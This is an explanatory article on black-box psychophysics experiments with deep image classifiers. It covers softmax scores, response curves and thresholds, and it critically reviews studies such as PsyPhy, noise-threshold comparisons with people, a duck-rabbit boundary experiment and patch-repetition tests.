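# Psychophysics on deep image classifiers: what input-output experiments can and cannot explain

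## What does it mean to do psychophysics on an image classifier?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how an observer's answers change when an experimenter changes a stimulus by known amounts. An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a named category, such as "school bus" or "bald eagle". In the late 2010s, several groups of researchers treated the classifier as the observer. They blurred, rotated or covered pictures by measured amounts and recorded the classifier's answers. These experiments are a form of black-box probing, in which the researcher studies a trained network only through its inputs and outputs, not through its architecture or internal settings.

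Researchers work this way because the inside of a modern classifier is hard to interpret, even with full access to it. AlexNet, whose success in 2012 made such classifiers standard, has about 60 million adjustable numbers (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*). Reading those numbers would not tell anyone why the network labels one photograph of a bus "school bus" but not another.

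### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers in these experiments are deep neural networks, which are very large collections of simple units that each combine numbers from other units and pass on a result. The network's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs better match the known labels of a large set of pictures. After training, the weights stay fixed. The usual training set has been ImageNet, with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. On 50,000 photographs from outside its training set, AlexNet left the right category out of its top five answers 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the best program of the year before. By 2023, Wichmann and Geirhos report, the best networks had brought this error rate below 1%.

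A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel for red, green and blue. The last layer returns one raw score per category, which can be any positive or negative number. A function with the name softmax then converts the raw scores into class scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides by the total:

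class score of category j = exp(o_j) / [exp(o_1) + exp(o_2) + … + exp(o_q)]

Here o_j is the raw score of category j and q is the number of categories. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a worked example with three categories (cat, chicken and dog) and raw scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives class scores of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The label is the category with the highest score, so this picture gets the label "chicken".

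Since the class scores must add up to 1, each depends on all the others. Suppose that a change to the picture lowers the raw score for cat from 1.0 to 0 and leaves the other two raw scores alone. The class score for chicken rises from 0.69 to 0.79, although the raw score for chicken has not changed. An experimenter who sees only the class score for chicken cannot tell whether the evidence for chicken grew or the evidence for the other categories shrank.

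Class scores also need careful interpretation because their size depends on the scale of the raw scores. Multiplying all the raw scores by four before applying softmax would give chicken 0.99, and dividing them by four would give it 0.42. Neither change affects the ranking, so the label stays the same. Whether a network is right 69% of the time when its class score is 0.69 is a question of calibration, which has to be tested separately. *Out of the Black Box* (Ouarti and Carmona, 2018) calls the output a probability throughout, but also cites a warning from the machine-learning researchers Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani that it does not measure how confident the model is.

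For many purposes, a better scale is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the class score. A class score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and chicken's 0.69 has log-odds of about 0.8. The log-odds scale shows changes at the extremes more clearly. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is barely visible on an ordinary plot, but in log-odds it is about as large as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. The scale also makes changes in raw scores easier to track. With softmax, a category's log-odds equal its raw score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other categories' raw scores (for chicken, 2.2 − ln(2.72 + 1.35) ≈ 0.8). So if a change to the picture adds 1 to a category's raw score and leaves the others alone, it adds exactly 1 to that category's log-odds, whatever the starting value. The same change might move the class score by almost nothing or by nearly 0.25, depending on where it starts.

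### What psychophysicists measure

Psychophysics began in 1860 with Gustav Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics*. Nobody can measure a sensation directly, so Fechner, who had trained as a physicist, expressed an increase in sensation through the relative increase in physical energy that causes it. *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik* (Wozniak, 1999) dates this idea to 22 October 1850. The zero of Fechner's scale was the threshold, the intensity below which a person senses nothing, and its unit was the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can report. From these and some further assumptions, he derived the law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, measured in multiples of its threshold value.

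Work on networks makes little use of Fechner's law itself, but it keeps the experimental procedure. The experimenter varies one physical dimension of the stimulus while holding the rest constant, and records performance at each stimulus level (the amount of the controlled change). Plotting performance against stimulus level gives a response curve. The threshold, in its modern sense, is the stimulus level at which this curve crosses a chosen performance value. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023) note in *Psychophysics* that the choice of value is arbitrary.

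The observer's task matters as much as the stimulus. When asked "did you see it?", a cautious person will say yes less often than a bold one with equally good eyes. Psychologists therefore often prefer a two-alternative forced choice, in which the stimulus appears at random in one of two places or time intervals and the observer must say which, even when it feels like guessing.

An early experiment by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow, reported in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), shows why it is useful to force an answer. One of them rested a fingertip against the beam of a post-office scale while the other either added a small weight and then removed it or did the reverse, in an order set by a shuffled pack of cards. The subject had to say which had happened and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that it seemed "nonsensical to answer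 at all". In one series, Peirce gave 706 answers with a confidence of 0, and 436 of them (about 62%) were right, where guessing would have given 50%. Errors across the whole experiment followed a smooth probability curve, with no sign of a level below which differences stopped having an effect, and the two men concluded that there is no fixed threshold. They proposed measuring sensitivity by the difference at which an observer errs one time in four. They also found that if p is the chance of being right, average confidence was roughly proportional to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).

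### The network as observer

Any system with overt behaviour can be the observer in such an experiment, and Hexley and colleagues include computational algorithms. When the observer is a network, a label or class score replaces the person's spoken answer. The experiment doesn't require assuming that the network has sensations. Ouarti and Carmona, for instance, track how the class score of one category changes as they manipulate the picture, and do not use a perceptual threshold.

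A network is in most practical ways easier to test than a person. Peirce and Jastrow managed 150 trials per person in a two-hour sitting. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) tested five networks on photographs. They used one starting photograph for each of the 1,000 categories and 200 altered versions of it per type of change, or about a million images per type of change across the five networks. They also tested 24 people, who did five trials per type of change, all at a single stimulus level. Once its weights are fixed, a network does not tire or improve with practice, and the order of the pictures does not affect its responses.

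An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same picture. Human perception is noisy, so near the threshold a person sometimes detects a stimulus and sometimes misses it. Hexley and colleagues attribute the S-shape of human response curves to this noise, without which the curve would be a step. For a standard network and a single picture, the curve is a step, at least for the label, which changes from right to wrong at some degree of blur and may change back. The smooth curves that researchers publish for networks come from averaging over many pictures, which the network starts to misclassify at different levels. The slope of such a curve therefore reflects how much the pictures differ from one another, whereas the slope for one person judging a single stimulus many times reflects perceptual noise.

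Researchers can add noise to a classifier on purpose. RichardWebster and colleagues ran a version of AlexNet five times with a random half of the units in two layers switched off, a technique called dropout. Most runs gave consistent results, though for one type of change two runs differed by as much as 16.5 percentage points.

An experimenter can ask a person a new question, such as "which of these two is the same object as the first?", but a classifier can only score an image against a fixed list of answers. An ImageNet classifier must spread a total score of 1 over its 1,000 categories for any picture, even a plain black square, because it has no way to return "none of these".

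### Labels, class scores and internal activations

How much an experimenter can learn depends on how much of the system they can observe. At the lowest level of access, they see only the label, so they can detect only where the answer changes. They would miss a drop in chicken's class score from 0.69 to 0.42 if chicken still had the highest score. With access to class scores, they can also measure changes that leave the label the same. The full set of class scores also gives the difference between any two raw scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding class scores. The last level adds the internal activations, which are the values that individual units take for a given picture. Ouarti and Carmona compare work at this level to neurophysiology and reserve the word psychophysics for the first two.

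People outside the company that runs a classifier often see only labels and scores, because the network sits on the company's server. Google Cloud's image-labelling service, for example, returns label names, an identifier for each, a score between 0 and 1 and a measure of relevance to the picture. By default it lists at most ten labels, so a label whose score keeps falling during an experiment will eventually drop off the list. The scores aren't softmax scores. For a sample street scene the service returns "Street" at 0.87, "Snapshot" at 0.85, "Town" at 0.85, "Night" at 0.80 and "Alley" at 0.71, which add up to about 4 rather than 1. That fits a system in which several labels can apply at once and each gets its own score. In such a system, the point about rival classes pushing a score up or down does not apply.

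In much of the published research, by contrast, the restriction is voluntary. Both RichardWebster's group and Ouarti and Carmona used networks whose weights anyone could download, but treated them as black boxes so that their methods would work on any network.

The level of access can also change the result. RichardWebster and colleagues ran two kinds of test on the same five networks. One measured how often the network chose the correct label from 1,000. The other imitated a two-alternative forced choice. They recorded a late layer's activations for an altered picture, a matching picture and a non-matching one, and scored the trial as correct if the altered picture's activations correlated better with those of the match. When they rotated rendered objects about one axis, accuracy on the matching test fell moderately at the most extreme angles, while label accuracy fell below 20% at some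 points. Part of the gap surely arises because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among 1,000. But the matching test also used information that the label doesn't contain, and someone without access to the network's activations could not have run it.

### Four meanings of "explaining recognition"

Ouarti and Carmona begin by complaining that it is still hard to understand why an image is recognised or not. That question can be understood in at least four ways, and an experiment that answers it in one sense may not help with the others.

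The most modest is description, which means stating a regularity in the responses. When RichardWebster and colleagues shrank rendered objects to 20% of their size, accuracy on the matching test fell to about 60% or lower for all five networks, though a person could still clearly see the objects' structure. This fact about the networks is useful to anybody who plans to use them on distant objects. It holds on average over 40 categories but doesn't identify which of the shrunken objects will fail.

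Prediction is harder because it means stating in advance what the classifier will return for an untried picture, ideally picture by picture. An account can get the averages right and still predict individual pictures badly. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an example from work comparing networks with people. In 2021 tests of 52 networks on distorted images, those with the largest training sets came close to human accuracy overall, but the agreement between even the best networks and people about *which* images are hard was only about half as strong as the agreement among people. Prediction is also limited as a form of explanation, because a second network trained to copy the first one's answers perfectly would predict them all and still be exactly as opaque as the original.

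A third request is for the cause of a single answer, such as which feature of a particular photograph made the network return "school bus". A feature is a cause in this sense if the answer would have been different without it and with everything else the same. A general regularity is not enough to identify such a cause. Blur lowers accuracy on average, but the network may have misclassified a particular blurred photograph because of an odd camera angle, and would have misclassified a sharp version too.

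The last and most demanding is mechanism, an account of the steps inside the network that lead from pixels to scores. Wichmann and Geirhos make a related distinction between statistical models, which only need to get the mapping from inputs to outputs right, and mechanistic models, which are meant to identify the causal steps in between. It is easy to move from describing behavior to claiming a mechanism without noticing. After finding that blur greatly reduced performance even on the matching test, RichardWebster and colleagues inferred that the receptive fields of the networks' layers (the area of the picture that feeds a given unit) are too small to handle blur. They may be right, but the response curve would look the same if the receptive fields were large enough and the networks had simply learned to rely on fine detail, and the experiment did not vary the size of the receptive fields.

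Fechner made the same distinction in 1860. He wrote that a stimulus causes sensation indirectly, through bodily processes, and he separated outer psychophysics, which relates stimulus to sensation, from inner psychophysics, which would relate sensation to those processes. He had no access to the inner side and had to hope that someone would one day deduce it. A researcher with a downloaded network can read every activation, but Wichmann and Geirhos judged in 2023 that the methods for using such readings to understand what the network has learned were not yet mature.

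## How is a response curve or a threshold measured on a network?

To draw a response curve, an experimenter must pick a starting picture, alter it by known amounts and decide what counts as a correct answer. Each of these choices affects the curve. They are easy to inspect in PsyPhy, the framework RichardWebster and colleagues developed between 2016 and 2018, because its description sets out each step as an algorithm.

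### PsyPhy, step by step

PsyPhy first finds a preferred view for each category. It runs a set of candidate pictures through the network and keeps the correctly labelled one with the highest class score. The idea comes from research on people, who recognise objects most easily from certain angles. A network might do best with other angles, so PsyPhy repeats the search for each network. RichardWebster and colleagues deliberately chose candidate photographs from ImageNet's training set, which the networks had been trained on, to test each network as an "expert". They also rendered 3D models of 40 objects from ImageNet categories, each at 100,000 random combinations of angle and size, which gave 4 million images to search.

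A preferred view has the highest response only among the candidate images, and a slightly sharpened copy of the best photograph might score higher still. So they go a bit too far in arguing that a preferred view guarantees a starting point at the network's maximum, from which any change can only lower the response or leave it the same. The curve also shows only how robust the network's response is in this best case. An ordinary photograph with a lower class score would probably fail at a smaller change.

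The next step is to alter the preferred view at 200 stimulus levels, spaced more finely near the start. The photographs were altered by blur, occlusion, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), and changes of brightness, contrast and sharpness. The last three can go up or down, which made nine conditions. Each condition had about a million images, for a total of about 9 million. The rendered objects went through the same nine conditions, plus rotation about three axes and changes of size, for about 683,000 more images. The networks were AlexNet, CaffeNet (a near-copy of AlexNet with two kinds of layer in a different order), GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

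PsyPhy's two decision rules are the two kinds of test described earlier. The many-alternative task requires the right label out of 1,000, so guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. In the two-alternative task, the matching picture is the unaltered original and the non-matching one is the preferred view of another category drawn at random. Guessing would succeed half the time, so the accuracy of about 60% for objects shrunk to a fifth of their size is not far above chance. Only the many-alternative task is black-box probing, because the two-alternative task compares internal activations. The many-alternative task requires class scores to find the preferred view, and only labels after that.

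Each point on the curve is the share of correct answers at one stimulus level, with one trial per category. That means 1,000 trials for the photographs but only 40 for the rendered objects, where a single object whose label changes moves the curve by 2.5 percentage points. RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed each curve with a sliding average over 15 neighbouring levels. Researchers who test people usually fit a psychometric function instead, which also estimates the threshold and the slope.

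To compare types of change, they computed the area under each curve, scaled so that perfect performance gives 1. This area depends on the largest change tested. Suppose a network is always right up to a blur of 4 units and always wrong beyond it. On a linear scale, the area is 0.5 if the experiment ends at 8 units and 0.25 if it ends at 16, though the network is the same. The group warns about this for changes such as blur, which have no natural maximum.

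### What the curves showed

The oddest result in the many-alternative task was that raising the contrast of the photographs quickly lowered the accuracy of all five networks, while lowering it had little effect until the objects had very low contrast. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) had also found networks resilient to contrast changes and vulnerable to blur and noise. RichardWebster and colleagues concluded that driving systems built on such networks should perform well in the dark, where people with poor contrast sensitivity struggle.

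But a daytime photograph with its contrast turned down lacks the glare, sensor noise and deep shadow of a real night scene. The effects of raising and lowering contrast are also hard to compare, because raising it far enough turns pixels pure black or white and destroys detail, while lowering it mostly squeezes the same detail into a narrower range.

All five networks followed the same trend for each type of change. The group inferred that training data, which all five shared, influences behavior more than architecture does. But the experiment did not vary the training data, and several of the architectures are closely related. Similar curves are also weak evidence that two networks work the same way internally.

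The human check used only 24 participants (21 for contrast), who saw each altered picture for 50 milliseconds and had unlimited time to answer. People and networks showed some agreement in only two of eleven experiments. People did better than the networks in most of the others, but worse at lower contrast and, in one experiment, at higher brightness, where they trailed VGG-19 by about 9%. Each comparison used one stimulus level and at most 120 human answers. In the many-alternative task, people chose among three categories and the networks among 1,000, so a person guessing would be right a third of the time. The pictures were VGG-16's preferred views, which may not be the best views for people.

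### Why blur defeats a network

RichardWebster and colleagues blamed the failures under blur on receptive fields that were too small. Their curves could not establish this, and *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) reports an experiment that counts against it. The experiment tested VGG-16, one of the five PsyPhy networks. On sharp photographs, the right category was among the network's top five answers 90.88% of the time, but this fell to 60.97% with a blur that imitates an out-of-focus lens (a disk with a radius of 8 pixels).

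They then trained the network for three more passes through the training set, on a mix of sharp and blurred photographs. Its accuracy rose to 87.01% on the same blur and stayed at 90.59% on sharp photographs. The extra training changed the weights but not the architecture, so the receptive fields stayed the same size. Most of the loss must therefore have come from what the network had learned. Training on blur may not remove every weakness. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people still outperformed networks on blurred and noisy images after the networks had trained on those distortions.

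The blur experiment also shows that the level of a stimulus depends on how the picture is resized before it reaches the network. Vasiljevic and colleagues blurred every photograph at one fixed size and then resized it. On the strongest lens blur, the original network scored 60.97% when the shorter side was 256 pixels but only 22.52% when it was 512 pixels, because enlarging a picture also enlarges its blur. On sharp photographs, the network scored almost the same at both sizes. A blur threshold in pixels therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the picture's size when it was blurred and its size after resizing.

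### The same method applied to faces

Three of the PsyPhy researchers and two colleagues adapted the procedure to face recognition in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues, 2018). They tested five programs: VGG-Face, FaceNet, OpenFace, a simple three-layer network, and OpenBR, which uses hand-designed features. Such programs turn each face into a list of numbers, compare it with the lists for enrolled faces, and report a match if the similarity exceeds a cut-off, rather than choosing from a fixed list of categories.

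The procedure uses a step called "herding" in place of the preferred view. "Sheep" are people whose pictures match themselves well and others poorly. Herding searches for the cut-off that keeps the most sheep, and discards faces that cause errors even when unaltered. It started with 1,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set, and kept all of them for every program except OpenBR. The researchers altered the photographs at 200 levels per type of change, which produced about 5.5 million images and 13.7 billion comparisons. They also rendered 206 artificial faces with graded changes of expression, which added about 400,000 images.

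VGG-Face held up best overall. OpenBR beat several of the deep networks in most experiments, and merely closing the eyes of the rendered faces badly hurt the performance of three of the five programs. The most useful result was that FaceNet usually failed well before OpenFace once the faces changed, although its reported accuracy on the unaltered test set was higher (0.992 against 0.9292). Both programs were described as implementations of the same Google design.

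This led the researchers to compare the two programs' code and training data. They found differences in the training faces, the architecture and the software that locates and aligns each face. They suspected the training faces most, because FaceNet's developers had removed difficult pictures such as partly hidden faces. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. The response curves revealed a problem that the standard test had missed, and finding its cause would have taken further experiments that changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed.

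The researchers also tested 14 people, who picked the best match from three faces. The participants did well with photographs but struggled with the rendered faces, which looked more alike.

### From a curve to a threshold

A psychometric function turns a response curve into a few numbers. A common form is

performance at level x = g + (1 − g − l) × S(x)

Here S is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, often the logistic function. The lower limit, g, is usually the success rate of guessing, and l is the shortfall from perfect performance on easy stimuli, which in people can come from lapses of attention. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) fitted a function of this form to a blood cell classifier. It had no physical stimulus level to plot, so it used the classifier's uncertainty instead.

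Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured thresholds for eight networks and 20 people. The task was to sort 800 photographs, shown with different levels of visual noise, into 16 categories. The stimulus level was the share of signal in the picture, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise). The threshold was the level at which a fitted logistic function reached 50% correct, so a lower threshold means that the network or person reached 50% correct with more noise in the picture.

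| Type of noise | Mean threshold, people | Mean threshold, networks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each pixel | 0.255 | 0.535 |
| Spatially correlated, as in natural images | 0.315 | 0.446 |

People did better than the networks with both types of noise. Correlated noise was harder for people, but independent noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. The networks' results reflected their training as much as their design. After Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 on noisy pictures, its thresholds were lower than those of all 20 people for both types of noise.

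They also measured a threshold for each photograph, which is a harder test of whether a network behaves like a person. The thresholds of a VGG-19 trained without noise correlated only weakly with human thresholds (r = 0.24). The correlation was 0.53 for the noise-trained version, well below the 0.94 between groups of people.

Jang and colleagues excluded photographs that had no usable threshold, either because the network got the category wrong even without noise or because it gave the correct category when the image was only noise. In heavy pixel noise, the standard networks were strongly biased towards a few categories, including "hare". A network that labels pure noise "hare" would seem to recognise every hare at a stimulus level of zero.

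### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

A threshold can also mark the boundary between two categories. In *A Framework for Generating Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured where people and classifiers switch from labeling an image a duck to labeling it a rabbit. They made the images with Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. It first converts a prompt into lists of numbers, so the researchers could blend the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in any proportion. The stimulus level, α, is the rabbit's share of the blend.

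The experiment used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt. There were ten pictures for each combination, 300 in all. The analysis covered 19 people and eight ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to more recent designs such as ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. The people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit".

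The main text gives the psychometric function as

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(α − PSE)])

The PSE is the point of subjective equality, the value of α at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely. The number b sets how abruptly the answers change, and the slope of the curve at the PSE is b/4. The supplement adds a lapse term λ, so the curve runs from λ to 1 − λ and its slope at the PSE is (1 − 2λ)b/4.

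Hu and colleagues define bias as PSE − 0.5, so a negative bias means an observer switches to "rabbit" before the blend is half rabbit. Depending on the guidance scale, the average bias was between −0.006 and −0.031 for people and between −0.036 and −0.138 for the classifiers. In the most extreme case, the two answers were equally likely when the blend was only 36% rabbit.

The classifiers could tell ducks from rabbits. On 120 pictures made from pure "duck" or pure "rabbit" prompts, seven made no errors and AlexNet made one. But the bias depends on the pair of animals. With elephants and rabbits, it ranged from −0.061 to 0.031 for classifiers and from −0.019 to 0.026 for people. The midpoint of the scale is also arbitrary, since it is halfway between two prompts inside one particular generator. The difference between people and classifiers is the firmer finding, because both judged the same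 pictures.

The slopes are much less reliable. In the version of 30 October 2026, 43 of the 54 slopes printed for the duck-rabbit experiment lie above their own 95% confidence intervals. For people at a guidance scale of 5, for example, the slope is 6.20 and the interval runs from 4.385 to 5.886. The main text and the supplement also print identical sensitivity figures for people, although the main text defines sensitivity as b and the supplement defines it as the slope at the PSE, which is at most a quarter of b. Until a corrected version appears, these numbers cannot support the claim that classifiers have sharper boundaries than people.

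### An observer without noise

The slope of a classifier's response curve would be hard to interpret even if calculated correctly, because a standard classifier lacks the internal noise that shapes a person's curve. In the simulated observers of *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), the psychometric function goes from almost a step to nearly a straight line as sensory noise increases.

In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) list ways to make a network's answers vary, including injecting noise and drawing answers at random using the class scores as probabilities. Hu and colleagues used the second method. For each picture, they averaged the class scores of ImageNet's three rabbit labels and of its two duck labels, then divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. If the result was 0.7, the simulated observer had a 70% chance of answering "rabbit". They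 repeated the draws to create 19 simulated participants per classifier. These participants differ only in their random draws, so the spread among them does not measure how much separately trained networks would differ.

But the amount of randomness depends on the scale of the raw scores, even though that scale has no effect on the label. Suppose a simplified classifier has one duck label and one rabbit label, and the rabbit's lead in raw score grows steadily with α. The table shows the probability of drawing "rabbit" with the original raw scores and with those scores divided or multiplied by four.

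| α | Rabbit's raw score minus duck's | P(rabbit), scores ÷ 4 | P(rabbit), original | P(rabbit), scores × 4 | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.002 | duck |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.12 | duck |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 | rabbit |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.998 | rabbit |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.92 | >0.999 | rabbit |
| Slope at the PSE | | 0.625 | 2.5 | 10 | |

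All three versions give every picture the same top label and have the same PSE, 0.45, but their slopes vary by a factor of 16. An experimenter who compared only the slopes would conclude that one version was far more sensitive than another.

This kind of rescaling is routine, and engineers call it temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends it as a simple and often very effective way to make class scores match a network's real accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that it can be done from the class scores alone, by raising each to a power β and dividing by the new total. As β approaches 0, the scores become equal, and as β grows without limit, the top category's score approaches 1. Some experimenters set the scale themselves. To compare networks with people, *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural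 networks and humans* (2024) used a temperature of 0.2, which multiplies the raw scores by five, before sampling answers.

The PSE is less sensitive to β than the slope is, but β can still shift it when several labels stand for one animal. Suppose the three rabbit labels score 0.10 each and the two duck labels score 0.15 and 0. The averages are 0.10 and 0.075, so "rabbit" has a 57% chance. With β = 4, each score is raised to the fourth power before averaging, which gives more weight to the strongest label and lowers the chance of "rabbit" to 28%. The picture moves from the rabbit side of the boundary to the duck side, even though the ranking of the labels hasn't changed.

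An experimenter can also create variability by altering the network or adding noise to the picture, but must choose how much. Richard Webster and colleagues replaced a percentage of VGG-Face's weights with random numbers. With 6% replaced, its response to rising contrast stayed fairly stable from run to run, but with 10% its performance broke down. Adding random noise to the picture does not change the network. Each draw of noise makes a new picture, so the network can label the same photograph correctly on some draws and incorrectly on others. If the experimenter records only the top label, rescaling the raw scores cannot change the curve. Its slope then depends on the noise in the pictures and on how the network responds to it.

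## What happens when a fragment of an object is moved or repeated?

An experimenter can cut one piece out of a picture, paste it onto a plain background, and change only its position or the number of copies, whereas blur, noise and contrast changes affect the whole picture. Ouarti and Carmona used this fragment method on eight networks and concluded that deep classifiers share four properties.

### Four properties of a patch

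Five of the networks (VGG-F, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) were ImageNet classifiers. The other three (CaffeNet, VGGM12 and a second VGG-16) belonged to Fast R-CNN, a program that finds objects in pictures, and covered the 20 categories of a smaller dataset, Pascal VOC 2007. To match that number, Ouarti and Carmona chose 20 ImageNet categories, eight of them biological (such as bison and daisy) and twelve manufactured (such as airliner and cab).

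For each network and category, they cut four greyscale pictures into non-overlapping square patches of several sizes and kept the patch with the highest class score. The later experiments used patches a quarter as wide as the network's input (56 of 224 pixels for the ImageNet networks and 150 of 600 for the others).

The local property is that different regions of an image get different class scores, and larger patches tend to score higher. The spatial property is that the same patch scores differently in different places. The cumulative property is that adding copies of a patch can raise or lower the score. The activation-inhibition property is that the effect of another copy depends on where it goes, and the patch's score when it is alone in that place does not predict whether the copy will raise the score.

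The local property is plausible and fits with separate research on minimal images, the smallest crops that a viewer can still recognise. But the high scores, which ranged from 5% to 99%, came from patches enlarged to fill the network's input. In the other experiments, the patch kept its original size and was surrounded by black. The networks therefore had to recognise each fragment at a quarter of the width used to select it, and on a background unlike their training photographs.

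### Moving one patch

The most detailed test used a single patch from a picture of a cat. Fast R-CNN's VGG-16 had scored the whole picture at 0.99 for "cat". Ouarti and Carmona moved the patch step by step across a black image and recorded the "cat" score at each location. The highest score was 0.6 and the lowest was 0.00015, a ratio of 3,769 when calculated from the unrounded scores. In log-odds, the scores ranged from about −8.8 to +0.4. Moving the patch from the lowest-scoring location to the highest-scoring one thus had the same effect on the "cat" score as adding 9.2 to the raw score for "cat" and leaving the other raw scores unchanged. The move also changed the label, since a category that scores 0.6 must rank first and one that scores 0.00015 cannot.

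This result is striking, but it comes from one patch and one network. (Fast R-CNN also scores candidate boxes within a picture, and the paper does not specify the box.) The wider test covered all the networks and categories, but only 16 non-overlapping locations per patch. The last column below is the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is almost the same as the gap in log-odds when scores are this small.

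| Network | Average highest score | Average lowest score | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (Fast R-CNN) | 0.0047 | 0.00003 | 157.0 | 5.1 |
| VGG-16 (Fast R-CNN) | 0.0007 | 0.000001 | 572.4 | 6.3 |
| VGGM12 (Fast R-CNN) | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 | 1,237.4 | 7.1 |
| VGG-F | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.0017 | 0.00003 | 60.1 | 4.1 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0023 | 0.00001 | 208.5 | 5.3 |
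| VGG-16 | 0.0034 | 0.00002 | 161.6 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.0115 | 0.000005 | 2,262.5 | 7.7 |

Most patches were hardly recognised anywhere on the black image, so the ratios mostly compare a very low score with an even lower one. Ouarti and Carmona emphasise the ratio for ResNet-152, which was about 2,262 and reached 10,000 for the category "moped". An ImageNet network that spread its total score evenly across its 1,000 categories would give each one 0.001. At the best placements, VGG-F's scores averaged less than a third of that, and even ResNet-152's averaged only 0.0115.

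The small numbers still give some information, because a gap of 7.7 in log-odds reflects a large change in raw scores. But the scores that changed may be those of the rival categories, and the study gives no class scores for a plain black image. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether the patch in its worst location counted against "moped" or had no effect.

The way the scores were averaged is another problem. Allowing for rounding, each printed ratio matches the average highest score divided by the average lowest score, so it is apparently not an average of 20 separate ratios. A few categories can therefore dominate the result. If 19 patches peaked at 0.0001 and one at 0.228, the average highest score would be 0.0115, the same as for ResNet-152.

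Ouarti and Carmona propose the ratio as a new measure of a network's quality, with 1 as the ideal. A network that ignored location completely would get 1. But above 1, the ratio depends on the scale of the raw scores, as the slopes in the duck-rabbit experiment do. Doubling all of VGG-F's raw scores would roughly square its ratio, from 20 to about 400, without changing any labels. The ranking of the eight networks is therefore unreliable.

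### Repeating the patch

To test repetition, Ouarti and Carmona divided the black image into 16 cells and put the patch in the cell where it scored highest. They then looked for another cell where a second copy would raise the score, and continued until no further copy raised it. In a second search, they looked for cells where a copy would lower the score. They defined the gain as the final score divided by the score with one patch. For every category and network, the gain was above 1 in the first search and below 1 in the second.

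Much of this result follows from the search procedure. Because the search keeps only placements that raise the score, the gain cannot fall below 1, and it stays at 1 only if a second copy fails to raise the score in all 15 remaining cells. If each copy were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, that would happen about once in 33,000 searches. The same applies to the second search. These gains would therefore appear even if the copies had haphazard effects, and their size partly reflects how many placements the search could try.

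A fairer test would have placed the copies at random, or put grey squares or patches of another category in the same cells. Comparing the results with those for the original copies would show whether the repeated fragment matters or whether any change to a black image would have the same effect. Ouarti and Carmona report no such comparison. They also give no figures for their claim that activating locations are unrelated to the single-patch scores, though they had the data to check it.

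The researchers also used the patches to fool VGG-19. Adding faint copies of them to 100 ImageNet photographs changed the network's label for 88, compared with 75 for another method, universal adversarial perturbation. Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of 85% for that method on the same network, which would make the difference much smaller.

### A network that adds up patches

One would expect some of the four properties from a very simple kind of classifier. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such classifiers, called BagNets, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which each unit can respond only to a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. It calculates raw scores for each square separately, averages them over the picture and applies softmax, so the arrangement of the squares does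 not affect the result.

A BagNet using squares 33 pixels wide had the right category among its top five answers 87.6% of the time. With squares 17 pixels wide, it scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. The design also lets researchers look up which squares contributed most. For the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed holding, these squares often showed fingers against a greenish background.

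In a BagNet, the local property holds by construction because every square has its own raw scores. Brendel and Bethge write that, for such a model, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Suppose the class score is 0.001 with one copy of a patch, and each further copy adds 0.5 to the category's raw score and nothing to the others. Ten more copies raise the class score to 0.13, a 129-fold gain, without any special interaction between the copies.

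Repeating a patch can also lower a class's score in this model if the patch contains more evidence for another class. Brendel and Bethge found that typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer in BagNets, so a picture filled with copies of a typewriter's keys might be labeled "handheld computer".

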